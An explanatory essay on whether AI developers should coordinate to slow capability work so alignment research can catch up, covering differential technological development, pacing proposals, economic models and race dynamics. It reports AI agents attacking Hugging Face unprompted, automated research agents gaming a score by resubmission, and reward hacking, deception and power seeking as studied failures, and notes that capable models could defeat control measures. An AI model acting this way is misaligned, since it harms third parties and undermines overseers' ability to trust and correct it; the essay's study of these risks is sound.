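# Should AI safety organisations work on coordination among AI developers to speed up alignment research relative to capabilities?

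## What does it mean to speed up alignment research relative to capabilities?

Capability research makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, such as write longer programs, solve harder mathematics problems, and work with less supervision. Alignment research develops ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. It includes training methods that reward wanted behaviour, tests for deception, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A model can become more capable without becoming better aligned, and many alignment researchers fear that a very capable system with the wrong aims could do irreversible damage.

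Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini respectively and also employ alignment researchers. Safety organisations are separate from these companies, are usually non-profits, and mainly aim to reduce risks from advanced AI. At the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano worked on ways to align future machine-learning systems with human interests (interviewed in Filan, 2021). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute became known for mathematical theory about how to give a highly capable system a reliable goal. METR measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI models can finish on their own. People move between developers and safety organisations. Christiano, for example, had earlier run OpenAI's language-model alignment team.

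Speeding up alignment research relative to capabilities means making alignment research faster, making capabilities research slower, or both. This is called differential acceleration.

### Bostrom's proposal and Nielsen's reading of it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general version of this idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), and defined it as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He gave priority to beneficial technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it, because no ban is completely reliable in a world of many independent powers. With some technologies, a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people had some power over how fast each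 technology arrives, and perhaps over the order. In biotechnology, for instance, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to come early and biological weapons as late as possible.

According to the EA Forum topic entry *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. His later book *Superintelligence* (2014), quoted in *Differential technological development*, adds that it matters when a technology appears, who develops it and in what context, and that funding and other policy instruments can affect all of these.

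Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can be worthwhile, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He gives the example of nuclear technology, where public opposition plausibly stopped or long delayed certain designs without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. One could object that designs this expensive had no large commercial potential, so they don't count against Bostrom. Nielsen answers that commercial potential is "far from intrinsic" to a technology, because public sentiment, among other things, can change it radically. If the commercial incentive to build more capable AI models were fixed, speeding up alignment research would be nearly the only option, but if public opinion, customers and rules can weaken that incentive,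 slowing capability research is an option too.

Nielsen is less sure that anyone can say which technologies belong on which side. Many analysts of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield thought it would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield looks defensive. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies worth promoting, because it would help manage the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and suggests that opinion shifted with the danger people were worrying about. He wants independent evaluators from different backgrounds to keep revisiting such judgements.

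He counts successful alignment work as an example of differential technological development, but he raises what he calls the stability problem, which is that a developer that aligns its own system has done nothing about the systems other people build. An alignment result therefore reduces risk only to the extent that the developers of dangerous systems adopt it.

Nielsen also offers an explanation of why markets supply some kinds of safety and neglect others. After three crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because the risk to passengers was obvious and immediate. This feedback is weak when harm falls on third parties, takes years to appear or is hard to measure. The risks that concern alignment researchers mostly have these features, and a firm that spends time on them also risks falling behind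 its rivals.

### Two routes, and an invented example

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, calls the two routes *safety progress* and *capability restraint*. Safety progress comes from money, researchers, better tools, shared results and, increasingly, AI models that do part of the alignment research. Capability restraint means postponing a training run, holding back a release or not developing a particular ability. The two routes are compatible. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a policy of delaying risky technologies while investing in safety research, though it warns that the necessary coordination may be difficult.

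Restraint can also be selective. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies Bostrom's idea to different AI capabilities. It proposes limiting those that carry major risks, above all the ability to automate AI research. Generally useful capabilities, such as cancer screening, would remain unrestricted, and governments would subsidise those that help society cope, such as forecasting and policy analysis.

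Suppose, using invented numbers, that alignment needs 10 units of work before a dangerous level of capability is safe to build. If researchers complete 2 units a year and that capability arrives in 4 years, they will have done 8 units by then, which leaves them 2 short.

| Invented case | Units a year | Years available | Units done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Faster alignment research | 2.5 | 4 | 10 |
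| One year of delay | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Some of each | 2.25 | 4.5 | 10.1 |

The amount of alignment research that gets done is its rate multiplied by the time available, so increasing either by a quarter closes the gap. In both cases, alignment research has to finish before the dangerous system arrives, but it doesn't have to move "faster than capabilities" in any absolute sense.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a related distinction between a mismatch in timing and a widening gap between capability and control. Developers may deploy new capabilities faster than people can assess them and respond, but the gap widens only when capability grows faster than control. The mismatch in timing does not prove that this is happening, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may wait for further controls before deploying.

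Delay may have benefits besides giving researchers more time to work. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model of how fast to scale up a risky technology. In the model, a dangerous technology can become safe, at a rate that stays the same or falls as its scale grows. Waiting is then valuable because people learn how dangerous the technology is and work on its harms while these are still easier to mitigate. The paper says the wish to "buy time" in this way is widespread among frontier AI labs.

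### Why the date of a result matters

The invented example gives every unit of alignment work the same value no matter when it is finished. In practice, the value of a result depends on when it arrives. A reliable test for deception can shape a model if it is ready before the developer trains that model. If it arrives a year later, it can only help with the successor, provided that the first model has done no irreversible harm. According to the essay on restraint, people need enough time at each stage of development to make sure that the systems they build in the next stage will be safe.

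Alignment research is not always more valuable when done earlier. Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2014 that people see distant risks less clearly, so research done long in advance may address the wrong problem, or one that later tools would have made easy. He thought it quite plausible that direct research on specific problems at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. But he thought work that attracts new researchers or corrects a field's direction might be worth ten times as much early on, because its benefits accumulate. At the time, the median expert in a recent survey gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The less time remains, the weaker his case for delaying direct research. Ord also saw reason to do some of it early as a hedge, because if the danger comes sooner than expected,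 fewer people will have worked on it and each contribution will have counted for more.

Adding people also doesn't speed up some research. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can share 900 of these and work in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. In this scenario, if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) is 26 years away, bringing it forward by 2 years is fatal because 24 years is too short to solve those four problems, even if the world gets all 900 shareable years of work in exchange.

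On those assumptions, the two routes are no longer interchangeable. In the 10-unit example, extra staff might not raise the rate to 2.5 if the last units have to be done one after another, while a year of delay would still help. But Soares's conclusion depends on a figure of 25 years that he made up for illustration. A reader of the note objected that engineering is much easier to divide than mathematics, citing the rapid technical progress of wartime. Another participant replied that alignment is still far from a well-specified engineering problem. It remains unclear how much serial work is left, and anyone comparing money with time has to estimate it.

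### Where alignment work and capability work overlap

Alignment and capabilities research often overlap. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted scores. The method appeals to alignment researchers because people can often recognise a good answer, even though nobody can write down a complete rule for one. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI for that reason.

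A model that does what people want is also a better product. OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the following January. Christiano defended his work on RLHF that month in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which led to an argument in the comments about how much RLHF had sped up capabilities. One critic credited it with most of ChatGPT's success, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capability research as much as about $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano thought that RLHF had made only a modest difference to the model, and that ordinary training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. Another commenter credited ChatGPT's success to its convenient, free chat interface.

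The two came closer once the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept a figure of that size. He estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic still expected more harm because, in the critic's view, this money was aimed more directly at general AI than most investment is. All of these numbers are guesses. The nearest thing to a test compared two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, but commenters pointed out that their training data might also have differed. It is fair to conclude that RLHF served both alignment and capabilities, but much harder to say in what proportion.

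One commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work was either neutral or harmful. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, has real effects, and that one has to weigh the good effects against the bad.

Alignment and capabilities are hard to separate in other areas too. A commenter on Soares's note observed that scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge, often yields more capable models when it succeeds. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* gives the example of prompting a model to "think step by step", which looked like a simple way to draw out deeper reflection but worked across many kinds of task and inspired new training techniques. A reader of Forethought's proposal doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that meaningfully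 automates AI research.

It helps to judge research by its effect on both the pace of alignment work and the date dangerous capability arrives, whatever the research is called. In the invented example, suppose a new method raises alignment work from 2 units a year to 2.2, but also makes models so useful that dangerous capability arrives six months sooner. Researchers then complete 7.7 units in three and a half years, fewer than the 8 they would have completed without the method. If dangerous capability arrived only three months sooner, they would complete 8.25 units, which is more than 8.

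### The range of coordination

Coordination covers any arrangement in which developers change their conduct because they expect others to do so too. The loosest form is an informal norm, such as not disclosing methods that mainly raise capability. Developers can also run joint research or share safety tests and results. More formally, they can agree on specific conditions, such as when to postpone a training run or how to limit their pace, as some heads of frontier developers urged in 2026. Governments can put similar duties into law, which binds firms whether or not they agree, or into a treaty with other states.

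## Would an agreement between developers favour alignment research?

If the main frontier developers agreed to slow their capability research and kept to the agreement, alignment research could gain in four ways. More calendar time would pass before anyone built a dangerous system. Researchers would have longer to work with each generation of models before the next one replaced it. Developers could move staff and computing power from capability research to alignment work. They might also share more if they feared one another less, so that fewer teams would repeat the same experiments. A slower pace would not guarantee all of these gains, and the value of the extra time would depend on what researchers achieved with it.

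### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument for giving alignment research more time. He claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

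Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which he thought had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly that summer. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

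Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, because models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time used for running the companies' operations more carefully, alignment, interpretability, and testing. He had singled out interpretability in an earlier essay, writing that AI as a whole was ahead of efforts to understand its inner workings and was moving very quickly.

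Amodei doesn't estimate how much alignment work remains, so his "year or two" is a judgement, and other people who favour slowing down think it far too short. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align AI far beyond human ability. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubted that good operations and moderate caution would be enough. In 2025, alignment researchers at Anthropic had written that a definitive solution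 "could easily take many years". A large reduction in risk may well come sooner than a definitive solution, so Amodei and the researchers could both be right, but "a year or two" is not a reliable estimate of how long alignment will take.

An agreement may also delay progress less than it appears to. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successors. Lifland's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, even if developers applied it to every improvement from January 2027. Delaying one pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These are middle values from very wide ranges. In the 10-unit example, two extra months at 2 units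 a year would add a third of a unit, compared with a gap of 2 units.

Nobody has measured how much safer a month of research makes AI. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out the consequences in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The paper models a developer that promises to keep the monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI below about 1%, and to delay no new capability by more than 12 months, since a rival might otherwise overtake it. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, which estimates that at full speed the most dangerous stretch of development lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

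In this scenario, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the developer devotes all its computing power to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the work takes about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. But if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the same protection would take more than 34 months, and no rule could keep the danger below the ceiling within the permitted delay. Amodei's view that current models have made alignment research much more productive is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't establish how productive safety research is.

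Slowing down also adds risk in Gan's model. An AI system already in use might act against its developer's intentions in any given month, and a slower schedule means more months of exposure. Each step up to a stronger system carries a separate risk, which going slower does not by itself change. So delay reduces total risk only if alignment research lowers it by more than the longer exposure raises it.

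### Is AI research about to speed up?

Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement is widely shared inside the companies. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A report that August by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the letter relies on three claims: that developers are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. The letter gave no specific justification for any of them.

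The Institute found evidence that AI research is becoming automated. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and in a simple forecast, METR predicts that AI models will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. According to the Institute, models are improving exponentially at software engineering. They also seem to be improving quickly at research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth trying, but the evidence for this is less clear.

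Automation is less certain to make capabilities grow faster. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models began a steeper trend, but independent tests by the research organisation Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A shortage of data could slow capability growth, and gains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. In a shorter version of the analysis, Fist and Khan add that limits on computing power and diminishing returns to research could keep growth at its current rate. Epoch's finding is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "drastically faster", unless he was thinking of models that outsiders had not yet tested.

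The Institute considers the risks plausible but hard to measure. They include new means of attack arriving before defences, the concentration of power in one company, and loss of control. Loss of control is the most relevant to alignment, because models might improve faster than developers' methods of monitoring them. In the 10-unit example, if automation brought the dangerous capability forward from 4 years to 3 and left the pace of alignment work unchanged, researchers would complete 6 units instead of 8. Even without automation, they would be 2 units short. The case for more time is therefore stronger if AI research is about to speed up, but it doesn't depend on that.

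Because of this uncertainty, the Institute proposes conditional pacing. Experts would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. Developers would shift resources away from an activity only once it crossed that level. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

### Longer with each generation of models

A race may also make alignment research less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that much of this research works only if developers are able to hold back. The paper calls this the safety research dependence argument and offers it as a reply to advocates of racing, who often say that alignment research will make the race safe.

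In a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer has a *safety range*, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a *capability frontier*, the level it has reached. Alignment research raises the safety range and capability research raises the frontier. Risk evaluation tracks both and forecasts how they will change. Suppose a developer can safely handle level 6, has a model at level 5, and learns from its tests that the next model will be at level 7. That knowledge prevents harm only if the developer can postpone the next model. If competition rules out a delay, the developer will build the model despite knowing it is unsafe.

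Much of safety research consists of such evaluation, including tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of progress, and audits for hidden aims. Other methods work only within a limited range of capability. AI control, for example, is a set of precautions for using a model safely even if it has bad aims, and most researchers who work on it admit that a capable enough model could defeat it. Methods for supervising models are also of limited use if a developer discovers malicious behaviour but cannot stop.

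The argument is weaker for training methods. A better way to teach a model honesty is also useful to a developer in a race if it is cheap and quick to apply. A worrying test result can also lead engineers to retrain a model without delaying its release for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim only that racing makes these lines of research much less useful, which seems right for evaluation.

Their other point is that racing leaves less time for alignment research. Suppose that racing makes development twice as fast throughout. A model that would have been the most capable for 12 months is then the most capable for only 6, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their own work before its successor arrives. The same is true at every level of capability, so researchers make less progress in total before models reach a dangerous level. Competition also draws people and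 AI models away from safety and into capability work. Nobody knows how much work alignment requires, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it unwise to bet that less will be enough.

Researchers can go on studying an old model after a new one replaces it, but what they learn then comes too late to affect how the developer builds the successor. A more serious objection is that the argument depends on the amount of alignment work per month staying constant. If faster development also doubled the monthly output of alignment research, halving the time would not reduce the total.

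### Would a slowdown hold back alignment research too?

Some defenders of racing believe that alignment research speeds up as capabilities advance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons for this view. Results from weak models may not apply to strong ones, so researchers need to study strong ones. Capable models can also do alignment research themselves. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and use it to align more powerful systems, although it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. Google DeepMind also expects future AI to help people supervise AI. On this view, holding back new models would also slow alignment research.

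How much this matters depends on how far alignment work slows, and when. In the 10-unit example, a year of delay took researchers from 8 units to the 10 they needed. If they complete only 1.5 units a year during the delay because they lack newer models, they reach 9.5 units after one year and need 16 months to reach 10. The delay still helps, because any work done during it adds to the total.

A slowdown from the start could reduce the total amount of alignment work done. If it stretched the 4 years to 5 but kept alignment work at 1.5 units a year throughout, researchers would complete 7.5 units, compared with 8 without an agreement. They would need to complete at least 1.6 units a year to match that total.

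So the objection is strongest against slowing down while models are still too weak to teach researchers much, which is also Amodei's criticism of a pause in 2023. It is weaker against slowing down later, because developers keep the models they have already built. But Gan points out that although later research may be more productive, a late pause cannot repair harm done before it begins.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that safety is not only a technical matter. Legislatures need time to pass laws, governments to negotiate, and institutions to adapt. More capable models may help a little with these tasks but can't speed them up much, so society gains from slower AI development even if alignment research doesn't.

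### What alignment research is short of

A slowdown would hurt alignment research most if the field mainly lacks newer models, and least if it mainly lacks time. Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from an Anthropic study of August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. It starts from the premise that human researchers' time is the bottleneck in fixing known alignment failures. Someone has to propose a training method, run the experiment, and check that the fix works in new situations without making the model less capable. The study tested whether AI agents could do all of this.

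Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, and used it to train a small, openly available model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on several public safety tests, and the agent tried again.

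The rules were meant to ensure that any improvement came from the method. Agents were not allowed to train the small model to imitate a stronger one, or to train it on the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one safety test for each failure hidden from the agents.

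The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing the task), 82% for deception, 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. The best method for each of the ten failures also improved results on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

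For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents averaged 85% over several runs and the human ideas averaged 20%, though the best automated method did only 20% better than the best human one. The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Even so, the agents cost far less, at about $4 an hour each for their use of Claude, compared with about $150 an hour for a researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

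So a shortage of researchers may soon matter less for failures that existing tests can measure. But someone still has to create the tests, because an agent cannot improve a score that doesn't exist yet. An earlier study by Anthropic found that the main bottleneck was shifting from proposing and trying out ideas to designing evaluations. Some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test.

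People also have to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, and none of the 39 produced a method that the study reported. Mistakes are harder to find on questions without an objective test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the errors left in automated research will tend to be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because training selects for work that passes review. It adds that AI models may make unfamiliar kinds of mistake, offer arguments that people cannot evaluate, and repeat one another's errors because they share training data and methods.

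Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to test. Some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Extra calendar time would help most with these long experiments. More staff would help less, as in Soares's example of four problems that each take 25 years.

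The study offers evidence both for and against the need for new models. The agents relied on a very capable model, which supports the defenders of racing. But Chen and colleagues also asked a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to fix an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version. If a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, developers could make progress during a slowdown with the models they have. However, the two models were close in ability, and the experiment covered only the ten known failures.

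### Where freed staff and computing power would go

Developers that slow their capability research will have people and computing power to spare, and moving a small share of these to alignment could make a large difference. In Gan's scenario, a developer at full speed spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 45% on customers and 5% on safety. Moving a tenth of the capability share to safety would double the computing power for safety. The results would less than double, since each extra unit of computing power adds less than the one before.

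But the developer might prefer to use the freed resources to serve more customers. The Institute for Progress expects some of them to be used this way, and approves. Its version of pacing would shift resources towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI more widely, through new applications and more computing power for users. The Institute counts either as a success, but only safety research helps alignment catch up. The AI Futures Project lists one kind of pause in which all computing power serves customers. Gan's version of this pause leaves none for safety research, so alignment research would stop along with capability research.

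Customers are likely to want whatever computing power becomes free. Gan, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), cites a company filing in which Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded supply. A past promise also gives some reason to doubt that the freed computing power would go to alignment research. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to work on aligning superintelligence, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it never kept the pledge.

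Developers could also do more alignment research without slowing down. In Gan's second model, a developer shifts computing power from its customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, while capabilities arrive on their original dates. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Under the same limit on customers' losses, the best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point. These figures depend on assumed inputs, and 51% is still a terrible risk. But they suggest that how much developers put into safety can matter as much as their speed, and that an agreement covering only speed might miss much of the benefit.

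An agreement that only postpones training runs does not oblige anyone to do more alignment research in the meantime. Developers could waste the extra time, just as they could redirect computing power. Amodei accepts this, and writes that pacing must not become "an empty exercise". The delay would still give current alignment researchers more time to finish their work.

### Repeated work

Developers in a race have reason to keep their research ideas secret so that competitors cannot copy them. As a result, several companies may end up solving the same alignment problem separately. An agreement to limit the speed of development would reduce the pressure to keep ideas secret, but developers would still have to decide to pool their research.

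The Anthropic study includes a small test of how much sharing results helps. The five agents working on each failure could normally read one another's results. When Chen and colleagues removed this access in the sycophancy experiment, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each version only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance, and agents on one team are not rival companies. Still, the drop is what one would expect if researchers build on each other's results.

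Some repetition is useful, though, because two teams that reach the same conclusion by different methods give more assurance than one. When the agents had shared results, 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used the same published technique. If every developer relied on one method and it had a flaw that nobody could see, all their models would have that flaw.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

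People could keep building data centres during a pause in capability research. The computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If it kept growing during a pause, developers could move faster afterwards than they did before. The unused capacity that builds up is known as a computing overhang. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this effect in Gan's model, where a developer that slows down or pauses has more computing power when it reaches each later level of capability.

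Faster research after a pause can make up for much of the delay. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples in a year and that the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power. After a 12-month pause, a developer that again put half its computing power into capability research would therefore start out twice as fast as before. On these assumptions, development that would have taken 18 months without the pause takes about 11 months after it, so the pause delays completion by only about 5 months.

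The extra computing power can also help alignment. In Gan's scenario, a developer that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, which frees three eighths of the total for other uses. In one of Gan's plans, the developer first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then repeats the original schedule at the original speed and uses its spare computing power for more safety research. If that research is just productive enough for the developer to keep both of its promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. But customers would have no service at all for two years and would lose 13% of the service's value over five years.

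The plan works only if developers keep to the original speed after the pause, even though they could go much faster. An agreement that expired after a year would leave them free to use all their new computing power to catch up. But Gan treats the growth of computing power as fixed. If developers expected a lasting limit on their speed, they might order fewer chips, and the overhang would be smaller.

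## When would rival developers keep to a slower pace?

An agreement to slow down helps alignment research only while developers keep to it, and each may gain by breaking it. Two developers might both prefer a slow, careful race to a fast, dangerous one, but either may still go fast because it expects the other to, or because it could win customers from a rival that held back. This is a collective action problem, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes that not cooperating is in its own interest.

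The three, who then worked at OpenAI, describe how the problem could arise in AI. One company cuts its safety work to move faster. Its rivals can then expect a worse place in the race, so they cut their safety work too. The companies end up in much the same order as before, but all of them are building riskier systems. Cooperating here means keeping safety work at an acceptable level, and companies that do so can still compete in every other way.

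Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they don't usually compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulators, courts and customers already penalise drug companies for their failures. These pressures are weaker in AI, partly because of the market failures Nielsen describes, and partly because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The argument also holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If latecomers do just as well by copying the leader, as they do in some markets, developers have less reason to hurry.

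### Five factors that favour restraint

Whether it pays a developer to hold back depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back too, and on what each combination of choices is worth to it. Call the chance that the rival holds back p. Let a be the value of both holding back, b the value of holding back alone, c the value of racing alone and d the value of both racing. Holding back is the better choice if

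p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this comparison. The first, high trust, is a high value of p. The other four change the payoffs, and therefore how much trust a developer needs in order to hold back. With invented payoffs of a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, a developer should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

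| Factor | Change in the invented case | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Above 67% |
| Shared upside | Both holding back is worth 12, not 10 | Above 50% |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone is worth 2, not 0 | Above 50% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth 6, not 8 | Above 50% |
| Shared downside | Both racing is worth 2, not 4 | Above 50% |

If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, no amount of trust would be enough to keep the developer to a slower pace. It would do better by racing, whatever its rival did, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known and hardest kind of collective action problem.

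Each factor has a counterpart in AI. Many people signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, committing themselves to avoiding an arms race. This gives each of them some reason to trust the others, though the commitment is abstract. Customers who pay more for safer systems increase the shared upside. Pooling solutions to safety problems reduces exposure, because a careful company then falls less far behind a careless one. A fine for releasing an unsafe model reduces the advantage of racing alone. Developers give more weight to the shared downside once they understand how much harm careless systems could do, as many in the field did after researchers exposed biases in software used by criminal courts.

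Companies are also more tempted to cut safety work when they are almost level, because a small cut can decide which of them leads. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI responded to this danger by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A project that believed the promise could be more careful near the end, with less risk of being overtaken.

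Askell and colleagues propose four strategies for making cooperation more likely. The first is to correct mistaken beliefs, such as that developers can safely ignore the risks, or that their interests conflict more than they do. The second is joint research on problems whose solutions every developer could use. The third is to let outsiders see more of how companies develop AI, by explaining decisions about releases, admitting visitors to laboratories, or paying people to find faults in a system. Companies can open up a little at a time, with each step depending on the last, so that neither side ever risks much. The fourth is to reward high standards and penalise low ones, through praise and criticism, money, law, or privileges such as early access to new computing hardware.

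The paper doesn't measure how much any of these would change a developer's conduct. Its best evidence comes from other industries. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally consider more successful than Responsible Care, a similar scheme in the chemical industry. A likely reason is that a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties. Self-regulation may therefore depend on outside pressure to reduce the advantage of breaking the rules.

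Repeated interaction can also help developers keep to a slower pace, because it lets them build trust and retaliate against a rival that breaks its word. But very rapid progress would leave fewer rounds for this, and Askell and colleagues note that the race would then look more like a single decision. If recursive self-improvement speeds up development as much as Amodei expects, it could weaken this reason for restraint when alignment researchers most want more time.

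### The number of rivals and what they know

In an earlier model, the danger also depends on how many developers compete and how well each knows its position. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

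Two other numbers affect the choice. One is enmity, or how much a team minds losing, which runs from 0 if it doesn't care who succeeds to 1 if a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The other is how much capability varies between teams. If it varies widely, cutting safety does little to change who wins.

If both numbers are 1 and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the paper's formulas give a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount in either case. But the added danger matters to the team only if it wins, and with five teams each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so each has more reason to take the risk.

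If every team instead knows everyone's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% with two teams, and from 80% to 83% with five. The leader now sets its safety level by the size of its lead. If the runner-up is close behind, the leader has to cut most of its precautions to stay in front. The risk is lower when teams don't know each other's capability, because none of them can tell that it is in a close race.

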